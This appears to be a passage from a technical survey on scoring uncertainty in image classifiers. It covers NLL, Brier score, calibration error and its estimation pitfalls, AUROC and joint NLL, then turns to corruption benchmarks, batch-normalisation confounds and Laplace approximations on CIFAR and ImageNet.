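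$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(p(k \mid x_n) - \mathbb{1}[y_n = k]\big)^2$$

The Brier score runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. Some papers also divide by the number of classes $K$, including Ovadia and colleagues and *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020). *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) uses the sum over classes. On CIFAR-100, dividing by $K$ makes the score 100 times smaller, so a Brier score of 0.37 in one paper and 0.0037 in another can describe the same predictions. All Brier scores below use the sum.

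The Brier score is much less sensitive to small probabilities than the NLL. Lowering the probability of the true class from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 4.6 to the NLL but about 0.02 to the Brier score. The two forecasters therefore break even at a slightly different accuracy, 75%. At 76% accuracy, the 0.9 forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.442 against 0.448, while the 0.6 forecaster has the better NLL, 1.71 against 1.74. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) notes that such reversals are possible in general, but Ashukha and colleagues found that the two scores correlated strongly over a wide range of models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

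### Expected calibration error and its signed version

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the predictions by confidence into $M$ bins, usually 15 of equal width, and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin $B_m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so Seligmann and colleagues also report a signed ECE, which leaves out the absolute value. A negative signed ECE means the model is mostly overconfident, and a positive one means it is mostly underconfident. The signed ECE equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, so the choice of bins does not affect it. Overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others, so they always report both versions. In their experiments the two usually had almost the same size, because most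 models erred in one direction on nearly all predictions.

Each of the two forecasters fills a single bin, so its ECE is the gap between its one confidence value and its accuracy.

| Score | Clean, 0.9 forecaster | Clean, 0.6 forecaster | Corrupted, 0.9 forecaster | Corrupted, 0.6 forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| NLL | 1.46 | 1.51 | 3.50 | 3.01 |
| Brier score | 0.370 | 0.400 | 0.909 | 0.758 |
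| ECE | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Signed ECE | −0.10 | +0.20 | −0.40 | −0.10 |

### Winning on corrupted images without recognising them

The 0.6 forecaster scores worse than the 0.9 forecaster on clean images and better on corrupted ones by NLL, Brier score and ECE. But it treats sharp and foggy photographs the same way, because its probabilities are those of the 0.9 forecaster with a temperature of 1.36 applied to every image. A method that does badly on clean images and well on corrupted ones may therefore have only lowered its confidence everywhere.

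A forecaster that could distinguish corrupted images from clean ones could give its pick 0.8 on clean images and 0.5 on corrupted ones. Its NLL would be 1.42 on clean images and 2.99 on corrupted ones, better than both of the other forecasters on each. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it would average 2.21, compared with 2.48 for the 0.9 forecaster and 2.26 for one that gave 0.65 to every pick. In this example, a forecaster that cannot tell the two kinds of image apart can therefore achieve about four-fifths of the possible improvement over the 0.9 forecaster.

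A better score on corrupted images is therefore weak evidence that a Laplace approximation has detected anything unusual about them. Comparing it with the same MAP network at a higher temperature is more informative, because a single temperature applied to all images cannot respond to corruption. Ashukha and colleagues go further for images from the training distribution, comparing NLLs only after fitting the best temperature for each method.

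### Proper scoring rules

NLL and the Brier score share a property that ECE lacks. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if a forecaster who believes that the outcome follows some distribution gets the best expected score by reporting that distribution. The score is strictly proper if every other report does worse. If the true class probabilities are $q_k$ and the forecast is $p_k$, the expected NLL is

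$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k + \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The forecast affects only the last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise. In the example, a forecaster with accuracy $a$ who gives every pick the probability $p$ has an expected NLL of $-a\log p - (1-a)\log\frac{1-p}{99}$. Its derivative is zero at $p = a$, so the expected NLL is lowest when confidence equals accuracy.

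ECE also reaches its minimum there, but useless forecasts can reach the same minimum. Ovadia and colleagues point out that returning the overall class frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. On CIFAR-100 this forecast gives each class a probability of 0.01, so its confidence and accuracy are both 1% and its ECE is zero. Its NLL is $\log 100 = 4.61$, which is poor but not the worst possible, since the 0.9 forecaster would have a higher NLL if its accuracy fell below 34%.

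ECE can also fail to show whether a forecaster recognises corruption, the ability that matters most under shift. On the test set with equal numbers of clean and corrupted images, the forecaster that recognises corruption and the one that always gives 0.65 both have an ECE of zero. Computing ECE separately for clean and corrupted images distinguishes them, because the constant forecaster then has an ECE of 0.15 on each.

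Every strictly proper score contains a measure of calibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives the standard decomposition into reliability, resolution and uncertainty, which Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, writes as

$$\text{score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Miscalibration is how much the score would improve if each prediction were replaced by the true class frequencies among the images that received it. Discrimination measures how much those frequencies differ from the overall class frequencies. Uncertainty is the score from always predicting the overall class frequencies, which is 0.99 for the Brier score on CIFAR-100.

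If the true classes of misclassified images are spread evenly over the other 99 classes, both forecasters have a discrimination of 0.630 on clean images. The 0.9 forecaster has a miscalibration of 0.010 and the 0.6 forecaster has one of 0.040, which gives their Brier scores of 0.370 and 0.400. Corruption cuts the discrimination of both to 0.243, and changing the confidence of every prediction by the same amount cannot restore it.

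Resin used the decomposition to re-examine histogram binning, a recalibration method that had looked excellent by calibration error alone. The method replaces each class probability with the frequency at which that class occurred in the corresponding bin of held-out images. On average across seven networks on CIFAR-100, histogram binning without rescaling the new probabilities to sum to one reduced miscalibration from 0.039 to 0.003, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3% and the Brier score rose from 0.327 to 0.865. A smoothed version of isotonic regression, which fits an increasing curve instead of bins, lowered the Brier score to 0.320 and kept accuracy at 77.3%. Histogram binning has low miscalibration only when calibration is checked one class at a time. Its miscalibration is large under a stricter decomposition that checks the whole probability vector.

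The conflict also arises with Laplace methods, on a smaller scale. David (2025), in *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested a variant that samples weights from a narrow region around the MAP network. On ImageNet, ECE fell in all ten splits of the evaluation data, while NLL and accuracy became slightly worse. Temperature scaling had lower NLL and lower ECE than the new method, so the two scores did not conflict in that comparison.

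Proper scores such as the Brier score can rate a wrong prediction better than a correct one. Ahmadian discusses a three-class forecast of 0.51, 0.49 and 0 when the second class is true. The predicted class is wrong, and the Brier score is 0.520. A forecast of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 is right if the first class is true, but it gets a worse (higher) score of 0.653. Ahmadian calculates how large a penalty for wrong predictions would have to be to prevent such reversals. A penalty also makes the score more like a plain count of errors, and whether that is desirable depends on whether the user needs a decision or a probability.

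Accuracy strongly influences NLL. Ashukha and colleagues found a correlation above 0.86 between log-likelihood and accuracy across models, and above 0.95 after temperature scaling. If one of two separately trained networks has a lower NLL, the main reason may therefore be that it makes fewer errors. Comparing a Laplace approximation with the MAP network it was built on largely avoids this problem, because their accuracies are usually close.

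### Why calibration error is hard to measure

ECE is meant to estimate a calibration error that depends on the unobserved true accuracy at each confidence level. The accuracy measured within a bin has random error, and because ECE takes absolute values, errors in both directions contribute positively. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model with the confidence distribution of a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. With 200 images and 15 bins, ECE was consistently far above the true value of zero.

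If a model makes every prediction on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100 with a confidence close to 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, its true ECE is zero. But in a bin of $n$ images, the measured accuracy differs from 0.8 by about $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / n}$ on average. The expected measured ECE is therefore 0.012 with 15 bins of equal size and 0.032 with 100. Differences of around 0.01 between two methods therefore deserve little weight unless they recur across several training runs.

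Using fewer bins reduces the random error but can hide real miscalibration. Suppose half of the images in a wide bin have confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.8, and the other half have confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.7. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so it contributes nothing to the ECE, although confidence and accuracy differ by 0.20 in each half. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) describes this cancellation, and *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) lists it and sampling error as the two ways binning goes wrong. More data help only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of images. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that, under this condition, the bias becomes negligible for a squared version of the error.

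Equal-width bins add a further problem because modern networks give most images a confidence near 1, so one or two bins hold most of the data and the rest are nearly empty. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of predictions. Roelofs and colleagues found them less biased than equal-width bins for every binned estimator they tested. They also proposed increasing the number of equal-mass bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising from one bin to the next. They used each estimator to choose among three recalibration methods for ten networks. The choice matched that of a more careful reference calculation for seven networks with their estimator and for three with standard ECE.

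ECE also ignores every probability except the largest. Imagine that the 0.6 forecaster put its remaining 0.4 on a single class, and that this class was the true one whenever the pick was wrong. Its NLL at 80% accuracy would fall from 1.51 to 0.59, but its ECE would still be 0.20. Class-wise calibration error covers all the probabilities by computing a binned error for each class separately and averaging over classes:

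$$\text{SCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_{mk}}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(m,k) - \text{conf}(m,k)\big|$$

Here $n_{mk}$ is the number of images whose predicted probability for class $k$ falls in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(m,k)$ is the fraction of those images that belong to class $k$, and $\text{conf}(m,k)$ is their average predicted probability for that class. Nixon and colleagues call this static calibration error, and they call the version with equal-mass bins adaptive calibration error.

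With 100 classes, most of these probabilities are tiny and have tiny errors. If predictions and errors are spread evenly over the classes, the class-wise error of either forecaster is a fiftieth of its ECE, so an ECE of 0.10 corresponds to a class-wise error of 0.002. Some researchers leave out probabilities below a threshold to prevent this dilution, but the threshold is another arbitrary choice. Ashukha and colleagues applied such a measure on CIFAR-100 to a VGG network, an older convolutional design, and found that the ranking of methods changed with the threshold and with the number of bins.

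Nixon and colleagues show that two calibration measures can disagree completely. They recalibrated an ImageNet network by histogram binning, once with all classes pooled and once with each class binned separately.

| Measure | No recalibration | Classes pooled | Classes separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| Class-wise ECE | 0.224 | 0.181 | 0.156 |

Pooled binning greatly improves ECE, while separate binning scores worse than leaving the predictions unchanged. But separate binning is the best of the three on the class-wise measure. Each method does best on the measure that resembles its own procedure, so a low ECE is weaker evidence of good calibration for a method tuned to reduce something similar.

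*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate calibration error without bins. It uses the fact that calibration error equals the improvement in a proper score from the best possible recalibration. For the 0.9 forecaster on corrupted images, the best recalibration changes 0.9 to 0.5. This lowers the Brier score from 0.909 to 0.747, so the calibration error in Brier terms is 0.162. Berta and colleagues extend the idea to the absolute gap that ECE is meant to measure. They fit a flexible recalibration function on part of the test data and measure the improvement on the rest. An imperfect function misses some of the possible improvement, so on average the estimate does not exceed the true value. They also split the total into overconfidence and underconfidence, which do not cancel as they do in signed ECE.

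Berta and colleagues tested their estimator on real classifiers with new labels drawn from known probabilities, so they knew the true calibration error. With more than two classes, their estimate exceeded the true error in 5 to 10% of trials, compared with 99% for an existing estimator based on kernel smoothing. Their estimate typically recovered a little over 70% of the absolute error. The datasets were tabular and had 3 to 26 classes, so these figures may not hold for images with 100 classes.

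### AUROC for unfamiliar images

Researchers test whether a classifier is less confident on images that belong to none of the known classes than on familiar ones. The usual score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counted as half. If three familiar images have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones have 0.7 and 0.5, the familiar image has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

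AUROC depends only on how the images are ordered by confidence. The 0.9 and 0.6 forecasters both have an AUROC of 0.5, because neither varies its confidence, and lowering all confidences without changing their order leaves the score unchanged. Raising AUROC therefore requires separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones better, whereas NLL on corrupted images can improve without this. However, AUROC does not measure whether the probabilities are accurate. A network that gave 0.99 to every familiar image and 0.98 to every unfamiliar one would have a perfect AUROC of 1.

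Some papers use AUROC to test whether low confidence identifies a classifier's own errors. Ashukha and colleagues warn against comparing these AUROC values between models, because each model makes different errors and the detection task therefore differs too. If a network improves on the images it was least confident about, only its confident errors remain, and its AUROC can fall. The comparison is fair when the task is to detect unfamiliar images, since the same images count as unfamiliar for every model.

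### Joint predictions and dyadic sampling

All the scores so far judge one image at a time, so they cannot tell epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty when both lead to the same average probabilities. Joint NLL can. For a set of $\tau$ images it is

$$-\log \int \prod_{i=1}^{\tau} p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta$$

which researchers average over many sets. The product is inside the integral, so each setting of the weights has to explain all the labels together. A MAP network has only one setting, and its joint NLL is the sum of its NLLs for the separate images.

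*Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a bag of coins whose chances of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For one toss of an unknown coin, the best forecast is a 0.5 chance of heads. For ten tosses of the same coin, a forecaster who treats the tosses as independent gives ten heads a probability of 1/1,024. The correct probability is 1/11, because some of the coins are strongly biased towards heads. Anyone who wants to find the coins that land heads most often needs to forecast the tosses jointly, because a forecast that treats them as independent can't use earlier tosses to predict later ones.

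The choice of images in each set determines what joint NLL can detect. Consider three versions of the 0.6 forecaster:

- The fixed version has one set of weights and always gives its pick 0.6.
- The separate version has two equally plausible values for each pick, 0.95 and 0.25, and its doubts about different images are independent.
- The shared version has the same two values, but one setting of the weights gives 0.95 to every pick and the other gives 0.25 to every pick.

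All three average to 0.6 on any single image, so they have the same accuracy, NLL, Brier score and ECE. The table gives their expected joint NLL for sets of ten images at 80% accuracy, assuming errors are independent across images.

| Images in the set | Fixed | Separate | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different images | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.7 |
| One image ten times | 15.1 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Two images five times each | 15.1 | 11.6 | 13.0 |

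With ten different images, the separate version gains nothing from resolving its uncertainty about an image the same way each time, because no image appears twice. With one image repeated, the shared version is not penalised for linking unrelated images. Only the sets built from two images distinguish all three.

Osband and colleagues introduced dyadic sampling for this reason. The procedure picks two test images at random, builds a set of $\tau$ images by drawing repeatedly from those two (they use $\tau = 10$), computes the joint NLL of the set, and averages over many such sets. In their logistic regression experiments, dyadic sets of ten inputs could clearly separate an ideal forecaster from one that always gave 0.5, whereas sets of 10,000 independently drawn inputs could not, even with only five input dimensions.

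They then tested seven kinds of model on ten real datasets, including CIFAR-10. After tuning, the models predicted single labels about equally well, but their joint predictions differed greatly. The joint scores on real data correlated at 0.94 with those on artificial data. The networks were small, with two layers, and the averages included runs with as few as ten training examples, where uncertainty about the weights is unusually large. Osband and colleagues also concede that a model could do well on pairs and badly on larger collections of different images.

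Antorán, Padhy and colleagues (2022) adapted the procedure to CIFAR-100 in *Sampling-Based Inference for Large Linear Models with Application to Linearised Laplace*. They divided the test set into groups of $\kappa$ different images and resampled each group to fill $\tau = 10(\kappa - 1)$ places, so two images fill 10 places. They repeated this for ten random shuffles of the test set. Joint NLL is a total over all the places, so values for different $\kappa$ are not directly comparable. For these predictions they used Monte Carlo averaging instead of the probit approximation, which discards covariance. A deep ensemble had the best NLL for single images but not the best joint NLL, so the choice of score affects which method ranks first.

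## The image-corruption test and the 2019 study that established it

Much of the evidence on Laplace approximations under distribution shift comes from one kind of test, in which researchers corrupt a standard set of test images in fixed ways and score the classifier on them again. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built the suite of corruptions for ImageNet in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Ovadia and colleagues then used it to compare ways of producing class probabilities.

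### The corruption suite

The suite has 15 main types of corruption in four groups, plus one extra type per group.

| Group | Main types | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

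A program generates each corruption to imitate something that happens to real photographs. Motion blur imitates a quickly moving camera, and spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens. Where possible, the program varies the effect from image to image, so each photograph gets different fog, for example. Every type comes in five severities, from barely noticeable to so strong that little of the object is visible. The 15 main types therefore give 75 corrupted versions of a test set.

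Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 main corruptions, and they supply the four extra types for tuning methods. Some papers use only the main 15, and others use all 19, which gives 95 versions. Ovadia and colleagues used 16, including Gaussian blur. Averages over different sets of types are not strictly comparable, even for the same network.

### CIFAR-100-C and its averages

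CIFAR-100-C consists of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images with these corruptions applied. It contains all 19 types, according to galilai-group's data-loading program, *Source code for stable_datasets.images.cifar100_c*, so it has 950,000 images. These come from only 10,000 photographs, and the mislabelled ones recur in every version. A small difference between two methods that appears under all 19 types is therefore weaker evidence than the same result in 19 separate experiments.

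For CIFAR-100-C, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, average the error rate $E_{c,s}$ over the 15 main types $c$ and five severities $s$ with equal weights:

$$\text{average error} = \frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}$$

Four networks with standard training misclassified between 53.3% and 59.3% of the images by this measure. AugMix is a training method that mixes randomly altered copies of each training image and penalises the network when its predictions for them differ. It cut the error to between 34.9% and 42.7%, although none of its alterations overlapped with the test corruptions. Training can change accuracy on this test by 14 to 20 percentage points, so scores from papers with different training recipes are weak evidence about the methods those papers compare.

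On ImageNet, researchers conventionally divide a network's total error on each corruption type by that of AlexNet, an older network, and then average over types. The result, called the mean corruption error, is an average of ratios rather than an error rate, so it can exceed 100% for a network that does worse than AlexNet. A ResNet-50 that misclassifies 60.8% of the corrupted images has a mean corruption error of 76.7%.

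Equal weights also treat every corruption as equally important, although cars encounter fog far more often than frosted glass. ECE also depends on whether it is computed for each corruption and then averaged, or computed once on the pooled images, because pooling can let overconfidence under one corruption cancel underconfidence under another. NLL and the Brier score do not have this problem because each is an average over single images.

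### The 2019 comparison

Ovadia and colleagues trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, and tested both on 80 corrupted versions of the test images. They compared the MAP network against temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles of ten networks and stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a mean and a variance for each weight during training. They also applied dropout and SVI to the last layer alone. The sampling methods averaged 128 predictions per image. On CIFAR-10, they used an automated search to tune each method's settings for the best log-likelihood on 10,000 held-out clean images.

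Their main charts have one box per method at each severity. The box covers the middle half of the results for the 16 corruption types, and its whiskers reach the best and worst types. An appendix gives quartiles over all 80 versions. These are the CIFAR-10 results, where a quarter of the corrupted versions score worse than the upper quartile:

| Method | Brier score, median | NLL, median | NLL, upper quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile |
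|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 0.425 | 1.120 | 2.356 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.871 | 1.685 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.299 | 0.653 | 1.543 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| Dropout | 0.349 | 0.771 | 1.684 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| SVI | 0.363 | 0.823 | 1.628 | 0.064 | 0.187 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.416 | 1.086 | 2.275 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.431 | 1.158 | 2.352 | 0.135 | 0.275 |

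The paper's CIFAR-10 table has the labels of the two outer NLL quartiles swapped. The paper's Brier scores are sums over classes, although its formula divides by the number of classes.

Good calibration on clean images did not carry over to corrupted ones, most clearly with temperature scaling. A temperature that suits clean images is too low for badly corrupted ones. Temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.022 at the lower quartile and 0.180 at the upper quartile, compared with 0.031 and 0.110 for the ensemble.

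Temperature scaling, which fits one number on clean data, still beat the MAP network at every quartile on both image datasets. On CIFAR-10 it closed about half of the gap in median NLL between the MAP network and the ensemble, and about four-fifths of the gap at the upper quartile, which reflects the worst corruptions. On ImageNet, however, it lowered the median NLL only from 2.912 to 2.837, while the ensemble reached 2.446. On an ad-click dataset, temperature scaling raised the median NLL from 0.788 to 0.829. Later experiments compared temperature scaling with Laplace on CIFAR-100-C.

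Ovadia and colleagues concluded that deep ensembles did best overall and that dropout consistently beat temperature scaling. Their tables support the first claim better than the second. On ImageNet, dropout had a lower median ECE than temperature scaling (0.043 against 0.072) but a higher median NLL (3.046), which was also higher than the MAP network's. They also say both last-layer methods did worse than the MAP network on shifted images. That is true of last-layer SVI by median NLL, but last-layer dropout had a slightly lower NLL than the MAP network on both datasets. The last-layer methods therefore gave little or no benefit, which was a reason to expect little from last-layer Laplace, though Laplace fits its distribution differently.

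The 2019 study tested ensembles of up to 50 networks on images with Gaussian blur. Scores kept improving with size, but five networks gave most of the gain. Doubling the number of filters in the MAP and dropout networks did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium or strong corruption, so the ensemble's advantage did not come simply from having more weights.

The ranking was different on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. SVI had the lowest accuracy on clean digits but the best Brier score, by a wide margin, when the digits were strongly rotated or shifted. SVI was hard to get working on larger problems, and Ovadia and colleagues left it out of the ImageNet comparison. Results on an easy dataset may therefore not hold on a harder one. The study tested neither CIFAR-100 nor a Laplace approximation, though it listed Laplace among the popular Bayesian methods.

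### Synthetic damage and fixed labels

Artificial blur seems to be a fair substitute for real blur, at least for measuring accuracy. Hendrycks (2021) compared error rates on the suite's four blur types with those on real blurry photographs. A standard ResNet-50 had an average error of 65% on the artificial blur and 58.7% on the real photographs. Pretraining on a larger set of images reduced these to 59% and 54.8%, while training against adversarial examples (images altered to make the network misclassify them) raised them to 74% and 71.6%.

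The agreement did not extend to other kinds of shift. Larger models and pretraining both helped on corrupted ImageNet images, but neither markedly helped on DeepFashion Remixed, a set of clothing photographs. Pretraining did not markedly help on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes either. These results concern accuracy, so they do not show whether calibration on artificial corruptions predicts calibration under other kinds of shift.

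Corrupting an image does not change its label. *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) supplies one label file for all the corrupted versions in CIFAR-10-C, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100-C. A picture of a shrew is still labeled a shrew even if noise has made it impossible to tell from a mouse. The best possible classifier would have to lower its confidence on such a picture, so the test rewards lowering confidence when corruption removes information.

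But each class also keeps the same share of the images, 1% in CIFAR-100-C. When a camera moves to a new place, some classes may become common and others disappear, which changes the correct class probabilities even for a sharp picture. Researchers can test how a method handles this change on field datasets, but not with the corruption test.

### Batch normalisation as a confounder

Networks lose some accuracy on corrupted images because their batch-normalisation layers use statistics from clean images, which has little to do with what the networks have learned about the classes. Such a layer subtracts a mean from each signal and divides by a standard deviation. During training it computes both from the current batch, and afterwards it uses running averages from the clean training set. Suppose a signal had mean 4 and standard deviation 2 in training, and fog raises the mean to 7. For an average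 foggy image, the layer gives $(7-4)/2 = 1.5$ instead of 0, and every later layer then receives inputs outside its usual range.

The remedy is to recompute the mean and standard deviation on corrupted images, which requires neither labels nor retraining. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, did this with 32 random images from each corrupted version. Accuracy on CIFAR-100-C rose for all six of their networks:

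| Network | Original statistics | Recomputed statistics |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 38.9% | 44.5% |
| ResNet-56 | 43.8% | 48.0% |
| VGG-19 | 45.3% | 51.4% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 53.0% | 65.3% |
| ResNeXt-29 | 52.7% | 66.0% |
| DenseNet | 52.9% | 65.8% |

For ImageNet, it is possible to work out what share of the loss this explains. A ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76.1% on clean images and 39.2% on corrupted ones. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, raised the second figure to 50.7% by using all the images with the same corruption, which recovers about 31% of the loss. With only eight images at a time, accuracy was 48.6%. To make such small batches usable, they blended the new statistics with the old ones:

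$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{new}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of new images and $N$ sets the weight of the training statistics. With $N = 16$ and $n = 8$, the new images get a third of the weight. The variances are combined the same way.

In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) used the benchmark of Ovadia and colleagues with all 19 corruption types and recomputed the batch normalization statistics for every batch of test images. On CIFAR-10, this improved calibration as well as accuracy under shift and outperformed temperature scaling with the original statistics. When they combined it with an ensemble of ten networks, the Brier score barely changed with corruption severity. Batches of 100 images were enough, and statistics from one batch worked almost as well on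 later batches with the same corruption.

Recomputing can also reduce accuracy. Nado and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 62.0% to 58.3% on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs are new but not damaged, although ECE improved from 0.085 to 0.065. Schneider and colleagues found no benefit for networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. The method also needs several similarly corrupted images at once, such as a stream from one camera in fog, so a single uploaded photograph is not enough. Schneider and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results both with and without adaptation.

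A Laplace approximation keeps the batch-normalisation running averages of the MAP network. These averages are not weights, so the Gaussian does not cover them and the method cannot directly represent uncertainty about them, although distorted signals may still change the variance of the logits. If only one of two methods uses running averages, comparing them on corrupted images mixes the effect of the Bayesian method with that of batch normalisation. In the 2019 study, the SVI network for CIFAR-10 had no batch normalisation, so part of its advantage over the MAP network may have come from removing it.

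In an extreme case, Seligmann and colleagues found that using batch statistics removed the entire gap between familiar and shifted images on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. They therefore judged the dataset less useful for comparing Bayesian methods fairly.

### A repetition in 2026

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) followed the 2019 protocol on CIFAR-10 to test BatchEnsemble in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*. In this form of ensemble, all members share one weight matrix $W$ per layer, and member $i$ multiplies it entry by entry with its own rank-one matrix, $r_i s_i^\top$. Four members need 11.22 million parameters in total, compared with 44.71 million for four separate networks. Zamyatin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks for 75 epochs, used four members or four dropout samples, and averaged the results over five random seeds. All corrupted images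 were at the highest severity.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Clean NLL | Clean ECE | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted NLL | Corrupted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.237 | 0.034 | 55.8% | 2.545 | 0.323 |
| Dropout | 93.6% | 0.210 | 0.021 | 57.8% | 2.054 | 0.251 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.007 | 57.5% | 1.682 | 0.206 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.230 | 0.032 | 54.7% | 2.357 | 0.308 |

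The three older methods rank in the same order by NLL as they did in 2019. Their ranking by ECE matches the upper quartile of the 2019 results but not the median, where dropout was slightly ahead of the deep ensemble. Even the deep ensemble, which was almost perfectly calibrated on clean images, had an ECE of 0.206 at the highest severity. BatchEnsemble scored close to the single network, and their confidence intervals for corrupted NLL overlapped. Zamyatin and colleagues note that its inventors reported better results with larger networks and longer training, so BatchEnsemble's weak result here may be specific to this scale.

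On corrupted images, the deep ensemble was less than two percentage points more accurate than the single network. If nearly all of the miscalibration was overconfidence, the ensemble's average confidence was about 0.78, compared with 0.88 for the single network. Lower confidence alone could therefore account for much of the improvement in NLL. The repetition did not include temperature scaling, which would have tested this explanation, or Laplace.

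Zamyatin and colleagues attribute BatchEnsemble's weakness to a lack of disagreement among its members. They measured disagreement by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when all members give the same probabilities. On corrupted images it was 0.176 for the deep ensemble, 0.088 for dropout and 0.008 for BatchEnsemble. The dropout result shows that a method can stay near one solution and still produce substantial disagreement. This complicates the common explanation that separately trained networks disagree more because they reach distinct solutions, while methods that need less compute, including Laplace, explore the surroundings of only one.

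## Laplace on CIFAR-100 without shift: the 2020 comparison at equal temperature

In 2020, Ashukha and colleagues tested KFAC Laplace and seven other methods on CIFAR-100, using only clean images. With each method at its best temperature, averaging the predictions of 100 networks drawn from the Laplace posterior gave worse probabilities than averaging those of two independently trained networks.

### The networks and the methods

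They used four convolutional designs on both CIFAR datasets: VGG16, residual networks with 110 and 164 layers, and WideResNet-28-10, which has fewer layers but many more channels in each. They trained 128 copies of each design on each dataset from different random starting weights, 1,024 networks in all, to build deep ensembles of up to 100. On ImageNet, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, each of which took about five and a half days on one GPU.

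Besides deep ensembles and Laplace, the comparison covered dropout (for VGG16 and the WideResNet), stochastic variational inference (SVI), SWAG and three methods that save several sets of weights from a single long training run. Snapshot ensembles raise and lower the learning rate in cycles of 40 epochs and save the weights at the end of each cycle. Cyclical SGLD (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics) works similarly but adds noise to the gradients so the saved weights resemble samples from the posterior. Fast geometric ensembling starts from a network that is nearly finished training and uses cycles of two or four epochs. On the CIFAR datasets, each method averaged the predictions of up to 100 sets of weights, with one pass through the network for each set.

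Ashukha and colleagues drew weights from the Laplace Gaussian and ran the original network with them, without linearising it. A noise scale controls how far the samples are from the MAP weights. They tuned this scale on held-out images, then reused it for networks trained on the full training set. On CIFAR-100 the best scale was 0.478 for the 110-layer network and 0.022 for the WideResNet.

### Why the temperature has to be equal

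The overall scale of a trained network's logits is rarely the best one for new images. Two methods can therefore differ in NLL because of logit scale, which can be corrected by dividing the logits by a single number, the temperature.

The forecaster from earlier is right on 80% of clean images and always gives its pick a probability of 0.9, so its NLL is 1.46. A second forecaster is right on 82% but always gives its pick 0.97. Its NLL is 1.48, so it ranks lower despite making fewer errors. Using the best temperature for each forecaster matches its confidence to its accuracy. The NLLs fall to 1.42 and 1.30, which puts the second forecaster ahead.

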